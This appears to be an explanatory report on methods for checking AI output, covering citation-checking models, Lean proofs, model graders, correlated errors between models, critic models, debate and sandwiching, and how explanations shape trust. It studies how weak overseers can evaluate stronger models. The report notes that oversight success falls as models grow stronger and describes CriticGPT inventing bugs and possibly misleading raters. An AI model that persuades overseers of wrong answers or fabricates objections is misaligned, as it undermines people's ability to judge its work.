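In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI models check legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and planted five kinds of false citations in half of them. They added 300 AI-written descriptions of court decisions. The models being tested could search CourtListener and the web, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 caught the most errors, and Liu and colleagues report its results for each kind.

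| Kind of error | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% |
| Name and reference do not match | 97.1% |
| Misrepresented decision | 84.0% |
| Misquotation | 82.6% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% |

The result for misquotations is impressive because the researchers had changed only a word or two in each quotation and kept the meaning. The poor result for page numbers is mostly due to the free databases, which often lack official page numbers.

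False alarms were a bigger problem. Only 47.6% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error, although a few of the others contained real mistakes by the original lawyers. Some false alarms involved real decisions that are missing from CourtListener. The test included 129 citations that the researchers had not altered but that a lookup failed to find. GPT-5 flagged 24% of these as false, and the smaller model Qwen3.5-27B flagged 66%.

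In ordinary use, a larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset were false. If only one in twenty were false and GPT-5 flagged sound citations at the same rate, roughly seven out of eight flags would be false alarms. A user who gets a "not found" result should therefore check a paid database or a law library before accusing anyone of inventing a case.

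A check that finds no errors may still have missed some. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 37% of the excerpts, and this accounted for a quarter of the errors it missed. Half of all excerpts had no more than two citations, whereas the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. CourtListener also does not record whether a decision is still good law, so a checker that relies on it can approve a ruling that a later court overturned.

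### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker tests only whether a conclusion follows from stated definitions and assumptions, so it needs no database of facts. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small core program then accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects a faulty argument however fluent it is, so a reader can rely on an accepted proof without being able to follow it.

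The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, each with a version for the proof-checking software Lean. The question had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians have long had quick methods for calculating the determinant of a large grid. The theorem means that no comparably quick method exists for the permanent, since the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Few people can judge such a proof, but anyone with a suitable computer can run Lean on it.

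Somebody still has to check that the formal statement expresses what people meant. Suppose a chatbot writes a gift card program, along with a proof that no purchase takes a card's balance below zero. The formal statement is that for any balance and price, both natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), balance − price ≥ 0. Lean accepts this because it defines subtraction of natural numbers to stop at zero, so 20 − 50 equals 0. The proof is correct, but the statement it proves doesn't guarantee that the program refuses a $50 purchase on a $20 card.

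If a faulty definition makes a theorem false, the author will normally notice because the proof will fail. If it makes the theorem too easy, the proof will still succeed and the author may not notice. For example, if the formal version of VP ≠ VNP had allowed only additions, proving it would have been trivial and would have established almost nothing. Specialists therefore have to read the definitions, which is much less work than reading the whole proof. Many will do this for a famous theorem, but perhaps nobody will check the definitions used to verify a gift card program.

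The user should also check that the proof is complete. Lean lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, and issues only a warning. A built-in command lists every assumption a theorem depends on, including any skipped step.

Formal proof works for mathematics and some properties of programs, but it can't show whether a landlord may keep a deposit, because that depends on facts and legal judgement that are hard to define formally.

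### AI models as graders

For ordinary factual answers, the nearest equivalent to a lookup is a language model with web access that checks one claim at a time. Suppose a chatbot writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932 with the longest steel arch in the world. The model checks the date and the record separately. The date is right, but the record is wrong, because the Bayonne Bridge near New York had opened a few months earlier with a slightly longer arch. A reader who looked up only the date might have trusted the whole sentence.

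OpenAI's report on GPT-5 describes one version of this method. The model o3 listed the factual claims in an answer and grouped them into batches of ten. Another copy of o3 received each batch with the original question and answer, searched the web, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. The question and answer matter because a claim such as "it opened in 1932" can't be checked without knowing what "it" is.

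The 75% agreement that OpenAI found between human raters and a similar grader may be little better than chance. If the grader and the raters each called 80% of the claims true, they would agree on 68% by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. If each called half of them true, kappa would be 0.5. A low kappa would mean that the raters' verdicts only weakly support the grader's. It would not prove that the grader was bad, since the raters may have made more of the mistakes.

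A user can start a new chat with a model that has web search and ask it to list every claim in an answer and link to a page that supports each one. The user should then open the pages for the claims that matter most.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the wrong answers. If they always miss the same ones, both miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

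share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. For the two checkers in the example, the formula reduces to 1% + ρ × 9%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ by having 15 open models judge claims that the researchers knew to be true or false. The average ρ for the models' written verdicts was 0.25. At that correlation, the two checkers would both miss about 3.3% of wrong answers, more than three times as many as they would if their mistakes were unrelated.

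Choosing models from different families helped little. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, ρ was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two were related.

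*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

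Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The formula for discounting repeated questions gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate, independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

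According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, including about nine in ten of the questions the majority got wrong.

Disagreement between models is therefore more useful than a majority vote to someone who cannot judge the answers. If even one model gives a different answer, that is a reason to look the point up in a reliable source. Models will also contradict many right answers, so checking every disagreement is only practical where a mistake would have serious consequences.

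Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without an answer key. For example, the tester asks each model separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If two models say yes to both, they certainly share an error. If both reject the true statement and accept the false one, the method cannot distinguish them from two models that are right. Depending on the models and the data, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, so its count is a minimum.

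### Critics that point out faults

A second model can be more useful if it raises specific objections, because checking an objection is often easier than finding the fault. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticize summaries of short stories and articles. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. For summaries in which a person had deliberately planted a subtle flaw, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that criticisms raised the share of people who spotted it from 27% to 45%, so most people still missed it.

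The critic had to name a fault even when a summary was perfect, so readers had to discard the baseless objections. Models were also better at recognizing that an answer was flawed than at explaining the flaw, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. The task was fairly easy, since people could evaluate a summary themselves in about ten minutes.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. OpenAI paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's programs and describe them. The programmers then rated criticisms of the altered programs, and OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write criticisms they would rate highly. Because the programmers knew where the planted bugs were, CriticGPT could not easily get a high rating just by sounding perceptive.

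One of CriticGPT's successes involved the file access task that Perry and colleagues had given to programmers. The program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's location started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder whose name began the same way would also pass. A person who can't write code could test this by creating a folder called "/safedir2" and trying to open a file in it.

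CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than programmers who reviewed the code without help. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people. Programmers who worked with it raised fewer false alarms than the model alone but more than people alone.

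McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read its criticism agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In the other 76% of cases, the objection was either mistaken or too minor to matter much. When people rated answers from the same flawless-rated group again without any criticism, they lowered the rating by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The 24% and 6% figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and its criticism may have wrongly persuaded some raters.

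### Non-experts between a model and experts

The people who worked with CriticGPT could program. To test whether AI help works for people who cannot judge the answers, researchers use a design called *sandwiching*. They choose questions that the model answers better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to answer correctly with the model's help but without the experts, who reveal the correct answers only at the end. Their scores can then show whether the method brought the participants closer to the experts' level than either they or the model could get alone.

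For example, tenants could use a chatbot to answer questions about deposits, and housing lawyers could grade the answers. If the chatbot alone and the tenants using it are both right 70% of the time, the tenants may just be copying it. The method helps only if the tenants score higher than the chatbot does alone.

The evidence is mixed. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people consulting a model did better than either the people or the model alone, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). Two later studies in that paper, on subjects where participants were unlikely to know anything useful that the model did not, found no overall advantage for the methods they tested.

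Some researchers instead use *debate*, in which two models defend different answers and a person decides between them. They usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the person can question the model. Debate should help because each model can win by exposing the other's mistakes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and a single adviser on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read short arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with a debate, but did not clearly change with a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%).

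People did improve, but they were still far from reliable. They started below 50% partly because the researchers deliberately included many who held a false belief about the subject. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. For a group of that size, the final 57.6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Individuals who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of the judgements were that confident.

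*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported better results from an experiment on claims about COVID-19. People who judged debates were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time. But debates do not help every AI judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

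Debates may also become less useful as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight in four games. Debate worked best in those tests, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger. Carro and colleagues told the debaters which two statements to defend, one of which was always true, but a tenant who gets one wrong answer from a chatbot doesn't know which alternative a second model should defend.

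### Explanations that persuade

Most chatbot users see only one side of the argument, the explanation that comes with the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of an imaginary chatbot that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three sources, both, or neither.

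In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave school leavers science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them. Again, half of the AI answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw an argument for it, arguments for and against it, the model's full reasoning, or a summary of that reasoning. Each group had 25 people, who earned a bonus for correct judgements. The acceptance rates for this study and all the d′ values in the table are calculated from the published figures.

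| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*** | | | |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.3 |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 0.2 |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 0.1 |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | | |
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| With an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
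| With arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |
| With full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |
| With a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.3 |

In both studies, a one-sided explanation made people accept about five percentage points more of the wrong answers. It also made them accept more of the right answers, by 11 points in one study and 14 in the other. Negative d′ values arise because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers seemed more believable than the true ones.

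Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against an answer really improved people's judgement. Those arguments produced the lowest false acceptance rate, but showing the full reasoning did about as well by d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones. With only about 100 wrong answers per group, the difference between 53% and 47% could easily be due to chance. Asking a chatbot for the best case against its own answer is still an easy precaution, provided the user then checks the objections.

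Sources helped more clearly in the larger study, lowering acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68% when there was no explanation. These sources were real and mostly accurate, unlike the random citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment, which raised trust. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

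When the chatbot gave a wrong answer with sources, participants who opened at least one source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.
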